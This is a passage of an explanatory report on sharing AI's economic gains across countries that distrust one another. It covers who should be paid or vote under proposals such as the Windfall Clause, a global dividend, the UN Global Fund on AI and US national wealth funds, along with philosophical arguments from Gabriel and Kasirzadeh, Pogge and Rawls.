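# Who has standing when AI's gains are shared among governments that distrust one another

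## What does it mean to have standing in an AI benefit-sharing scheme?

AI benefit sharing means deliberately spreading the gains from artificial intelligence across borders by sharing resources, access to AI systems or money. Calls for it come from groups with different aims. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. A UN advisory body wants sharing to support development, and Trump administration officials have promoted access to American AI abroad to counter rivals. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) surveyed these calls in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* and found no existing initiative large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme.

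Having standing in an AI benefit-sharing scheme means holding a recognised position in it, as a person the money is for, as the body that receives the money, or as a party that votes on it. Anyone who built such a scheme would have to decide who has standing.

### Why the gains may pool in a few places

Training a leading AI model takes computing power that very few organisations can afford. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies made 91% of these models. The United States also hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. The research group Epoch AI counts chips by owner instead of location and finds similar concentration, with Amazon, Google, Meta,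 Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The supply chain behind those clusters is even more concentrated. ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the most advanced lithography machines, as TSMC does for leading-edge chips and Nvidia for AI chip design. Firms in that position can charge customers around the world well above cost. The profits go to shareholders, and the taxes on those profits go mostly to a few governments. According to the United Nations panel, other countries that rely on taxing wages would also lose revenue if AI moved production from workers to foreign-owned machines.

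How much there will be to share is very uncertain. The forecasts the panel collected range from less than 1% added to productivity over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold and labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. A share in the developers' profits is for now largely a claim on future profits. Leading AI companies' annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, but that doesn't show they are profitable, and in early 2025 Dennis and colleagues cited reports that some leading developers were losing money.

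### What could change hands

Dennis and colleagues use the term "frontier AI states" for countries that host the companies building the most advanced models. In January 2025, these were mainly the United States and China. Such a state, or its companies, could share the resources for developing AI, including computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It could share access to finished systems through cheaper subscriptions, subsidies or models that anyone may download. Or it could share money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

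Computing power and access have limited uses. A cloud credit buys only computing, which does little for a country that lacks engineers or for the roughly one-third of the world's people without reliable internet. Computing power and access can also help someone build or do something dangerous. Recipients can spend money on AI, clinics or roads, so Dennis and colleagues think they may prefer cash to gifts in kind of the same value.

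That freedom also makes cash difficult to share. A subsidised chatbot account serves whoever logs in, but a transfer of a billion dollars has to go into somebody's bank account, and the account holder has a large say in what it buys. This report focuses on money because it raises most sharply the question of who should be paid. Clare, Manning and Dennis warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a short summary of the longer report, that cash may do little for countries that want to take part in developing AI themselves.

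### Beneficiary, payee and voting member

Suppose an AI fund pays for school meals. A seven-year-old eats them. The education ministry signs the grant agreement and receives the money. A government on another continent, which paid into the fund, votes on whether to renew the grant.

The child is the beneficiary, whom the money is meant to help. The ministry is the payee, which receives the money and signs for it. The foreign government is a voting member, which votes on the scheme's rules and spending. Each holds only one of these positions, and that is not a fault in the scheme.

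Each position can also pass to someone else without changing who holds the others. If ministry officials steal, the fund can hire a charity to run the kitchens, and the child still eats. Aid specialists call this bypass, which means delivering aid through non-state or international bodies instead of the recipient government. If the fund sends cash to the mother's phone, she becomes the payee. Under any of these designs, the child's government may or may not have a vote.

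Arguments over whether a country "should be in" tend to confuse whether its people should benefit, whether its government should help run the scheme, and whether that government should receive the money on their behalf. A state can object to a dictator's seat on the board without showing that poor children under that dictator should get nothing, and the children's poverty doesn't entitle the dictator to receive their money. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) draw part of this distinction. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they treat the right to a say in how it is governed as a separate claim that probably holds too.

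Many poorer countries have had little say in AI governance. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of membership in seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, with 9% of the world's population, belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. The UN has since convened all 193 member states for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Brookings (2026) noted in a July briefing, but speaking in a dialogue gives a country much less power than voting on how a fund spends its money. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, reported that developing nations were still asking for a greater role at the end of September.

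### Four ways to arrange the payments

Four arrangements cover most of the ground. They differ in who fills the payee's position and in who controls the money.

| Arrangement | Payee | Who controls the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to individuals | Each person, or an adult in the household | The person who receives the cash |
| Payments through governments | The recipient state's treasury or a ministry | The recipient government |
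| Multilateral fund | Whichever ministry, charity or other body the fund approves | The fund's voting members, then the payee within the terms of the grant |
| Conditional aid | Usually a government | The payer, through its terms, and the recipient within them |

These arrangements can overlap. Conditionality, which makes payment depend on what the recipient is or does, can be part of any of the others. For example, a multilateral fund could pay only governments that publish their accounts, and a frontier AI state could offer benefits only to countries that accept its safety rules. Existing proposals also leave details open. The Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed appears from its name to be a multilateral fund. The Windfall Clause, a suggested pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits, could run through a trust, a global oversight body or organisations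 that pay individuals.

### Who distrusts whom

Those who pay fear diversion, in which money or goods reach someone other than the intended beneficiary, as when a customs officer sells donated laptops. In capture, which is worse, a narrow group gains control of the scheme or its money and uses it for its own ends, perhaps while keeping the accounts in order.

Recipients worry about whether the payer will keep its promise. A government that has hired teachers because it was promised AI money is worse off if the money stops than if it had never come. Dennis and colleagues expect potential recipients to be sceptical of such promises. Their scepticism would be reasonable, because no court can readily make a state keep such a promise, and most rich countries fall short on aid. The UN has a long-standing target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 OECD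 countries exceeded it in 2023.

A threat to stop sharing benefits can do as much harm as stopping. Once a country depends on the benefits, the frontier AI state can demand a policy change in return for continuing them. The United Nations panel also writes of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". Dennis and colleagues describe a subtler move, in which a frontier state restricts trade in technology that would have spread by itself, then offers to relax the restriction in return for a deal that preserves its lead. They also point out that some payers would regard this leverage as an advantage of benefit sharing. A government that wants to win allies against a competitor may be paying for influence over the recipient.

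The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a government that withholds chips from a rival will be unhappy to see a common fund send that rival money. Perfect bookkeeping would not remove the worry, because money is fungible. Once outside money covers a cost, the recipient can spend its own money elsewhere. If a fund pays for clinics that a state was going to build anyway, the state can spend what it saves on missiles, and an audit of the clinics would not reveal this.

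It is less clear whether sharing with a rival is dangerous on balance. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and draws a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. They also give the opposite argument, that a state confident of receiving a share has less reason to race. They imagine a dominant United States offering competitors limited, conditional benefits as reassurance. The models concern technology more than cash, so they are weak evidence about a fund that pays for school meals.

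These fears are hard to manage together because easing one can worsen another. Audits and a power to suspend payments reassure the payer, but suspension is exactly what the recipient fears. An income guaranteed for twenty years would reassure the recipient, but to a rival it would look like twenty years of support for an enemy.

### Equal shares, and between whom?

Dennis and colleagues leave open the central questions of distribution: whether every state should get an equal share of redistributed profits or company equity, whether resources should be distributed per person, and whether the least developed states should get more, or get it sooner.

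The formula for dividing the money greatly affects how much each state receives. If a $193 billion fund were split equally among the 193 UN members, each would get $1 billion, which is $1,000 per person in a state of one million people and $1 per person in a state of one billion. If the fund were divided per head instead, the larger state would get a thousand times as much as the smaller one.

A fund that pays every state an equal share treats states as the claimants. It also creates a financial reason to seek recognition as a new state, since a country that split in two would receive two shares instead of one. Allocating money by population removes that incentive, but it gives whoever keeps the population register a reason to inflate it. Neither formula determines who receives the money within a country. A fund could calculate a country's share by population and still send all of it to a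 ruler who passes none of it on.

The other question Dennis and colleagues leave open is at least as hard. Which institutions should anyone trust to distribute the benefits within a country, especially where governing institutions are weak? Paying people directly means outsiders decide how to allocate resources inside someone else's country, which becomes harder to defend as the sums grow. Paying through local governments raises worries about transparency and political interference. The report describes both concerns and does not choose between them.

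### If markets spread the gains anyway

Dennis and colleagues list redundancy first among the challenges to benefit sharing, since no special scheme is needed if AI's gains reach most people through ordinary trade. In that case, nobody would need standing. Customers would need a connection and perhaps a way to pay, but they wouldn't need a ministry to sign for anything or a board to vote.

There is evidence for this view. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded freely available language models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times, and prices for the leading systems were falling fast. AI use also extends beyond the countries that build it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranks the United States 21st in the world, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

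In the same figures, Microsoft found usage at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. Anthropic's researchers studied a week of Claude use in November 2025 and saw "no evidence that low use countries are catching up" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*). They did not see heavy users pulling away either. They explained the unevenness by income per head. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reworked their data and found that this explanation fails for middle-income countries, where much of the world lives, so poverty alone does not account for who gets left behind.

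Price was a barrier to using AI in January 2025. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Falling prices may remove that barrier, but they will not help people whom companies decline to serve. In the same month, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. China has strong models of its own, and downloadable models may reach some of the other countries, but a nurse in Minsk could not have gained access to those three services by paying more. Even in the market, then, a person's access to AI may depend on the country where they live.

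The objection is much stronger against sharing access than against sharing money. People can use AI every day without owning any part of what it earns, and a country could use AI at the same rate as the Emirates while its subscription fees went abroad. Markets also serve only people who have money to spend. In the full-automation scenario wages fall sharply, so people who live on their wages would have the least to spend when AI's output was greatest. Markets are most likely to suffice if the gains are modest, in which case there would be little to share.

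## What schemes have been proposed, and whom would they pay?

The main proposals for sharing AI's gains differ in who would fund them and who would be paid. Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers at the University of Oxford drafted in 2020, AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large future profits. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit organisation, wants to pay a regular dividend to individuals everywhere, starting with the poorest. The UN Secretary-General is asking for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to help developing countries. OpenAI and the US senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed a national fund that would hold shares in companies and pay out the returns at home. So far, the global schemes rely mostly on voluntary contributions, and the only proposal that has become a bill would pay people in a single country.

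### How the Windfall Clause works

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose a binding contract of the same name. They suggest 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a rough threshold for a windfall. They found no company in history that had earned that much.

The amount owed rises in brackets, as income tax does. In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so earning more never leaves a company with less. Because the brackets are set as shares of world output, they would still apply only to exceptional profits if AI made the whole economy much larger. On 2018 figures, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had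 passed 0.1%. Apple, at about 0.06%, would have owed nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, a little under a tenth of the total.

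The table below shows how much each person would get if the same brackets were applied to a world economy of roughly $120 trillion and the money were split equally among 8.3 billion people.

| Company's annual profits | Share of gross world product | Amount owed | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $1.30 |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | $30 |
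| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | $262 |

A company whose profits reached the threshold of 1% of gross world product, equal to about $145 for every person on Earth, would owe each person only $1.30. Large payments begin well above that threshold, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine any company's profits reaching 10% of gross world product.

In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper with the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argue that a company might sign because the windfall is unlikely, which makes the promise cheap. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future costs at 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at about $649 million, some 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in cash that year.

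The low expected cost also helps make the clause legal. American company law requires directors to act in the company's interests, but courts judge a donation by what the directors could expect when they agreed to it. However, the expected cost rises with the chance of a windfall. If that chance were 10%, the same calculation would give $6.5 billion. A company that believes it will transform the world economy therefore has much more reason to refuse than one that thinks the idea far-fetched.

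Signing would not guarantee payment either. Anna Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, points out that companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits to put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, favours global sharing but thinks the clause would need substantial redesign. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw part of the problem, and would make the contract cover a signatory's affiliates so that the signatory could not avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary. They also considered tying the payment to the company's stock-market value, which managers can't easily lower without angering shareholders. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

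A government could avoid some of this by taxing the windfall. The 2019 paper concedes that taxation may be the better policy overall, but defends the clause because it needs only a willing company, not a political majority. Tax revenue also tends to stay in the country that collects it, while a company can sign a contract that sends its money anywhere.

### Who would receive a windfall

The contract needs another party, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor. This body receives the donated money and either spends it or passes it on. It is therefore the first payee, and it could sue if the company failed to pay. They sketch what a distributor might look like but do not choose one.

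In one sketch, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund employs experts in fields such as public health and economics, who give grants to whichever projects do the most good per dollar. Governments have no votes. Managers come from different countries and cannot approve grants that mainly benefit their own country. A cap also limits what any one nation can receive. The fund's charter could give outsiders a contractual right to sue managers who strayed from its purpose.

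Such a fund could easily leave out most countries, because the cheapest ways to improve lives tend to be in the poorest ones. O'Keefe and colleagues think people elsewhere might object to getting nothing, even if the money did more good that way. They suggest reserving a set amount each year for projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population. This would win support in richer countries but leave less money for the people who need it most.

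Another rough proposal would put the money in a legal trust with every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. The trust could pay cash or invest for later generations, and beneficiaries could sue the trustees, as they can with an ordinary trust. This right would be of little use to most of them. A farmer in Niger who thought the trustees had cheated her would have to sue in whichever country hosted the trust, over a share worth perhaps $30. The trust might also buy out the AI company, possibly after a majority of living beneficiaries agreed. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question of how to run a trust for so many people to later work.

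Their AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to use AI on problems in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. National governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share the seats on its oversight board. The companies would bring useful knowledge, but they would also be voting on how to use money they had given away. O'Keefe and colleagues want to limit powerful actors' influence over the windfall, but they also want the scheme to appeal to companies enough that they sign. They suggest that grants could require recipients to publicise the company's part in a project.

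O'Keefe and colleagues also say that everyone should have some voice, since the money is meant for everyone. They mention electing some of the decision-makers by popular vote and giving intergovernmental organisations a role, but don't settle on either. The clause specifies what a company owes but leaves almost everything that happens afterwards vague.

### A dividend for individuals, poorest first

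The Windfall Trust that exists today shares its name and much of its aim with the legal trust in the 2020 report. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, which was turning it into a separate organisation in late 2024. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* starts with a fund in which everyone born on Earth has a share. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first, with the eventual aim of a minimum income for all.

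Under what Yelizarova calls a global dividend, a fund would hold and invest part of the wealth that AI creates and make regular payments to individuals. Those individuals would be both beneficiaries and payees, and governments would be neither.

Small versions of such schemes exist. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money since 1982. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the state's fund at $91 billion and this year's payment at $1,200. Yelizarova notes that Alaskans don't own the fund, and that the state can cut the dividend when its budget is short. Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians have firmer rights, because tribal law protects the payments they receive out of casino revenue. These payments run from $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, and children's shares are held in trust until they grow up.

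Neither example does much to show whether the world could afford a dividend. Paying 8.3 billion people Alaska's $1,200 would cost about $10 trillion a year, or 8% of gross world product. A Windfall Clause signatory with profits equal to a tenth of the world economy would cover only about a fifth of that. Yelizarova replies that AI may create new wealth and make goods much cheaper, so modest payments would buy more than they do now. Both may happen, but they are assumptions about the future the dividend is supposed to prepare for.

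The $251 billion from a company at 2% of gross world product would come to only $30 each if shared among everyone, but about $300 each if the poorest tenth were paid first. For someone living on $2 a day, $300 is five months' income. The order of payment would matter greatly in the early years, so whoever drew up the list of the poorest communities would have a great deal of power. Yelizarova does not say who that would be, or who would vote on the dividend's size.

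It is also unsettled whether people could sell their claims. Yelizarova points to Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many people needed cash and had little experience of markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became extremely rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which Yelizarova credits to public education campaigns and a steadier economy. But a poor family might understand what its claim on future AI profits was worth and still sell it because it needed cash now, which education would do little to prevent.

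Yelizarova considers three ways to finance the fund besides the Windfall Clause. The fund could acquire shares in AI companies early, though nobody knows whether the profits will end up with AI developers, chipmakers or the businesses that use their products. AI developers could require companies that automate large parts of their workforce to pay into the fund, but only if the developers cooperated. Governments could tax AI profits and send part of the revenue abroad. Yelizarova admits that this would be hard to arrange and expects a crisis to make it easier, as the Depression and the Second World War did for the Bretton Woods conference that created the IMF and the World Bank.

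That history gives only partial support. The industrial-era reforms that Yelizarova also cites, such as public schools and pensions, were national. The Bretton Woods institutions operate across borders, but they mainly lend to governments. Neither is a precedent for paying people in other countries an income as a right.

For now the Trust is mostly doing research. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company gave the Trust one of 14 grants in August to expand working groups in the Americas and Europe and to start an international one. OpenAI also helped to fund the 2020 report on the Windfall Clause, so it has been funding research on how to make payments for a global dividend that it might one day have to pay for itself.

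### The UN's Global Fund on AI

The UN proposal is much smaller and would not pay a dividend. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to give developing countries basic skills, data and affordable computing power. His target was $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. He named no donors in the speech.

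The $3 billion fund makes more sense as a way to help a limited number of countries get started than as a payment to everyone. Dividing it equally among the world's people, which is not the plan, would give each person 36 cents. One per cent of gross world product is 400 times as much as the fund.

Guterres had set out the details the year before in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report the General Assembly had requested. It sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some basic computing equipment, perhaps in a university, and are testing AI in areas such as health or farming. Tier 4 countries build leading models. With $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund could help a group of countries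 move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years.

Most of the countries at the bottom are likely to be among the 92 that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing, or small island developing countries. If the fund reached its full target and split it evenly among all 92, each would get about $33 million, which could pay for training and shared computers. The fund would not give countries a stake in AI companies' earnings, and Guterres has not proposed that it should.

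Contributions would be voluntary, with governments and philanthropists providing most of the money. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise his target of $3 billion from these donations alone, the platforms would have to include $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower. His model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. This precedent is less encouraging than he implies, because the charge took almost twenty years to raise less than his target for AI, and it was compulsory, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time.

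Two other proposals would change who pays and when. Donors could back bonds with money they had promised for later years, which would raise cash immediately. In a debt swap, creditor countries could cancel a poor country's debts if it spent an equivalent amount on AI. The debtor government would receive no new money, but it would keep what it had owed, with less freedom over how to spend it.

It is less clear who would be paid. The United Nations report criticises existing UN funds for not always paying national governments or other outside bodies directly, which suggests that the new fund would. Organisations would apply for grants with a plan and a budget, and some payments might depend on results. The report also stresses "national ownership", so a government would presumably have a large part in any project on its territory, but the money could plausibly go to a ministry, a university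 or a UN agency.

A steering committee would guide spending. Its members would include donors, UN bodies and other interested groups, among them "representatives of beneficiaries". That phrase could mean finance ministers or students in the training programmes, who might want very different things. Guterres doesn't say how many seats each group would have or whether donors could outvote the rest. Smaller donors and civil society organisations would have an advisory group instead.

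### National funds that stop at the border

Deciding who has standing is much easier for a national fund than for a global one, because the state already keeps a register of its people. The state can also make companies contribute. These advantages may explain why national proposals moved faster than global ones in 2026.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that included a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and might pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the company's aim of giving "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States, although it adds that solutions "must ultimately be global". The fund has no global part, so a Kenyan who pays for ChatGPT would add to the profits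 behind Americans' dividends without receiving one.

OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to decide where the fund's money would come from. It calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Gardels cites a more specific proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, under which companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. A fund that kept those shares would own a little over a fifth of each company after ten years. By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

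Sanders proposes a far larger transfer, made all at once. His bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would make the largest AI companies transfer half of their shares to a public fund. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5%, or $350 billion, would give everyone in the United States about $1,000 a year. If it were shared among everyone in the world, each person would get $42. An American senator has an electoral reason to pay only Americans, and about seven in ten Americans supported the transfer in a June survey that Schena cites.

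The bill is also unusually clear about votes. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the federal government would gain voting rights and seats on company boards, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The researchers warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional. The transfer would also give one government considerable control over companies whose products people use worldwide, and a rival state might object to that control more than to the dividend.

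The White House has moved towards public ownership without promising anyone a dividend. Schena, a sovereign wealth fund researcher, counts 30 deals since January 2025 in which the administration invested a total of $27 billion in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. In June 2026 Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support taking stakes in AI companies too. Income from the existing stakes goes to the government, which has not assigned it to any particular use. If AI shares followed the same pattern, the Treasury would receive the income, with no beneficiary named.

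Schena lists Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the other governments that have begun to include AI-focused wealth funds in their long-term plans. A country with savings can buy shares in foreign AI companies and receive part of their profits without anyone's permission. Most countries in the UN's tier 0 can't, so national funds could widen the gap that a global scheme would be meant to close.

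The shares might also be a poor investment, and a state that took a half share in the industry would bear half of its losses. Prospect describes how Nvidia invests in AI companies that then use the money to buy Nvidia's chips, which makes it hard to tell how much of the boom is real.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States refuses global governance of AI, so it is very unlikely to let other governments vote on how to share the profits of American companies. It could still contribute to a fund for training and computers. China has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and South Korea has proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society".

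Many poorer countries have asked for something other than money. African governments and Barbados have demanded a say in decisions about AI, and Pakistan has warned about gatekeeping, in which those who already have a technology decide who else may use it. A global dividend would not give these countries a say. The UN's fund comes closer, since recipients might sit on its steering committee, but they would be voting on a $3 billion training budget, and the decisions they care about would be made elsewhere.

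### The proposals by role

| Proposal | Who funds it | Beneficiary | Payee | Who votes | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign, once their profits are large enough | Humanity in general | The distributor, then projects or individuals | Depends on the distributor: experts, trustees or a mixed board | Who the distributor is, and how to divide money between countries |
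| Global dividend | Possibly company pledges, shares, fees or taxes | Everyone, poorest first | Individuals | Not stated | Who runs it, who ranks the poorest, and whether people may sell their claims |
| Global Fund on AI | Governments, philanthropists and perhaps technology platforms, all voluntarily | Countries with the least AI capacity | Grant recipients, probably including governments | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including beneficiaries' representatives | How many seats each group gets, and who speaks for beneficiaries |
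| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | Citizens of one country | Citizens, if the fund pays out directly | Not stated | How to finance it, and what people abroad would get |
| Sanders's bill | The largest US AI companies, through a compulsory transfer of shares | The American public | People in the United States | A seven-member commission, with government seats on company boards | Whether it is constitutional |

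## Does the claim belong to persons, peoples or governments?

The best arguments for sharing AI's gains support a claim held by individual people, but they do not settle who should receive the money. A government can be the right recipient for a claim that belongs to its citizens, as a parent can collect a child's inheritance without owning it. Some philosophers think the claim belongs to whole peoples, and governments often treat it as their own. If three countries of very different sizes and incomes divide a fund of $1.11 billion, one person's share can range from 22 cents to $370, depending on whose claim the fund recognises.

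### Five arguments for a personal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit from technologies as far-reaching as electricity or advanced AI. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose gains are in question.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with human rights. People have rights to basic things such as food, health care and schooling, so they also have a claim on any technology they need to get them. Their own state has the first duty to help, but if it fails, the duty passes to whoever has the capacity to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most uses of AI are not yet necessary in this way, and that the argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

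An argument from beneficence has no such limit. Someone who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and AI developers may soon be in that position. Developers could reply that building advanced AI is very expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the expense is small relative to the good it could do. However, a duty to do good need not be a duty to anyone in particular. A company that ought to help some village doesn't wrong one village by helping another instead. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to share AI's gains, but it doesn't show that every person has a claim to them.

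A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that luckier people have a responsibility to make this fairer. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick deny that bad luck alone gives other people a duty.

The fourth argument is that AI developers owe something in return for the knowledge they use, because they draw deliberately and for profit on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and a huge stock of public writing and data. It is harder to see why they owe it to everyone, including newborn babies and fishermen on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could work out who contributed what, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. That may be a sensible rule, but it does not show that a newborn has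 earned a share. The argument could also favour rich countries, whose taxpayers financed much of the research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that large contributors may deserve more, provided that everyone gets something significant.

Finally, they argue that the world economy creates duties. Its trade rules and sanctions shape people's lives whether or not they agree to them. If those rules work unfairly, the people and companies who profit from them should help put that right. One rule they criticise lets a country's political elite sell off its natural resources without restraint.

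The argument from luck gives the strongest support to a claim that every person holds individually and that has no upper limit. A reader who rejects it can still accept that people in severe need have a strong claim, but has less reason to support a dividend that also goes to people who are comfortably off. Together, the five arguments don't establish how much anyone should get. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude only that everyone is owed something significant and that nobody has a moral right to keep all the benefits.

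They also allow the benefit to reach people through markets, charities or states, as long as people actually receive it and don't merely have a chance to. A transfer to a treasury therefore satisfies the claim only if it improves the lives of the people it was meant for. They treat a say in governance as a separate matter, so the claim does not depend on having a vote.

### Pogge's dividend, and what to do about corrupt governments

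In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge describes a Global Resources Dividend, under which countries would pay a small part of the value of any natural resources they used or sold towards ending severe poverty. Saudi Arabia would still decide whether to pump its oil, but it would owe a charge on every barrel, and its customers would bear much of the cost through higher prices. Pogge had in mind about 1% of world output. In an economy of $120 trillion, that would be $1.2 trillion a year, or about $1,450 for each person in the poorest tenth of the world.

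Pogge calls this a dividend because he thinks the poor already own a stake in the resources that others use up. He compares the stake to preferred shares, which typically pay their holders an income but carry no vote. A poor family in Malawi would therefore have a claim on the proceeds of Saudi oil but no say in how the Saudis ran their oilfields.

Pogge's dividend would be an awkward way to share AI's gains, because it would charge companies for the resources they use and not for their profits. Data centres use gas, copper and water, so their owners would pay something, but a company that earned billions from an efficient model might owe very little. To justify charging it for the profits themselves, Pogge's supporters would need a further argument, such as the one about shared knowledge.

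Pogge expected some governments to steal or waste the money. He proposed publishing rules in advance that would give more to governments that reduced poverty effectively, to give the others a reason to improve. Where a government was hopeless, the fund could give cash to poor people, support their own organisations, or work through UN agencies and charities. If none of these worked, the fund would spend the money in other countries where it could do more good.

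Spending blocked money elsewhere is hard to reconcile with a personal claim to it. Suppose a fund owes $50 to each of 20 million people, and their ruler blocks every way of reaching them. Spending the $1 billion elsewhere might save more lives, but they would lose their shares because of a ruler they didn't choose. If the shares were theirs, the fund should keep the money for them. Pogge's dividend can be spent elsewhere because it is meant to end poverty, not to give each person an equal share. AI proposals differ in the same way. The Windfall Trust starts from the idea that everyone has a share, while one of the funds that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would spend its money wherever it did the most good per dollar.

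### A duty to peoples that comes to an end

John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) focuses on duties between peoples and gives individuals a much smaller part. He used "people" to mean a society with its own government, a common life and a shared sense of justice. He preferred the word to "state" because states have traditionally claimed the rights to wage war for their own interests and to treat their populations as they like, and he thought peoples had neither.

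Rawls argued that well-ordered peoples must assist "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to run decent institutions. In his view, this duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs under decent institutions, even if it is still fairly poor. He imagined two countries that are equally wealthy at first. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country for the benefit of the second, because each had chosen its own path.

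Critics object that a country does not choose in the way a person does. A girl born in the pastoral country had no part in a decision made forty years earlier, and she might have liked a factory job. Rawls could answer that everyone lives with decisions made by earlier generations, including people within a single country. That answer is less convincing for AI, because a country with good courts, good schools and no advanced chips did not choose leisure over an AI industry. Rawls did say that peoples should correct the unjustified effects of cooperative organisations such as trade bodies. That duty might cover some of the damage if AI profits were concentrated in two or three countries, but it would not amount to a permanent dividend.

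An AI fund based on Rawls's ideas would pay for things like courts, schools and a working tax office in the weakest states, and would then close. The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI is somewhat similar, since it aims to raise countries from the lowest tier of AI capacity and includes no promise of an income afterwards.

### Who may sell what a people owns

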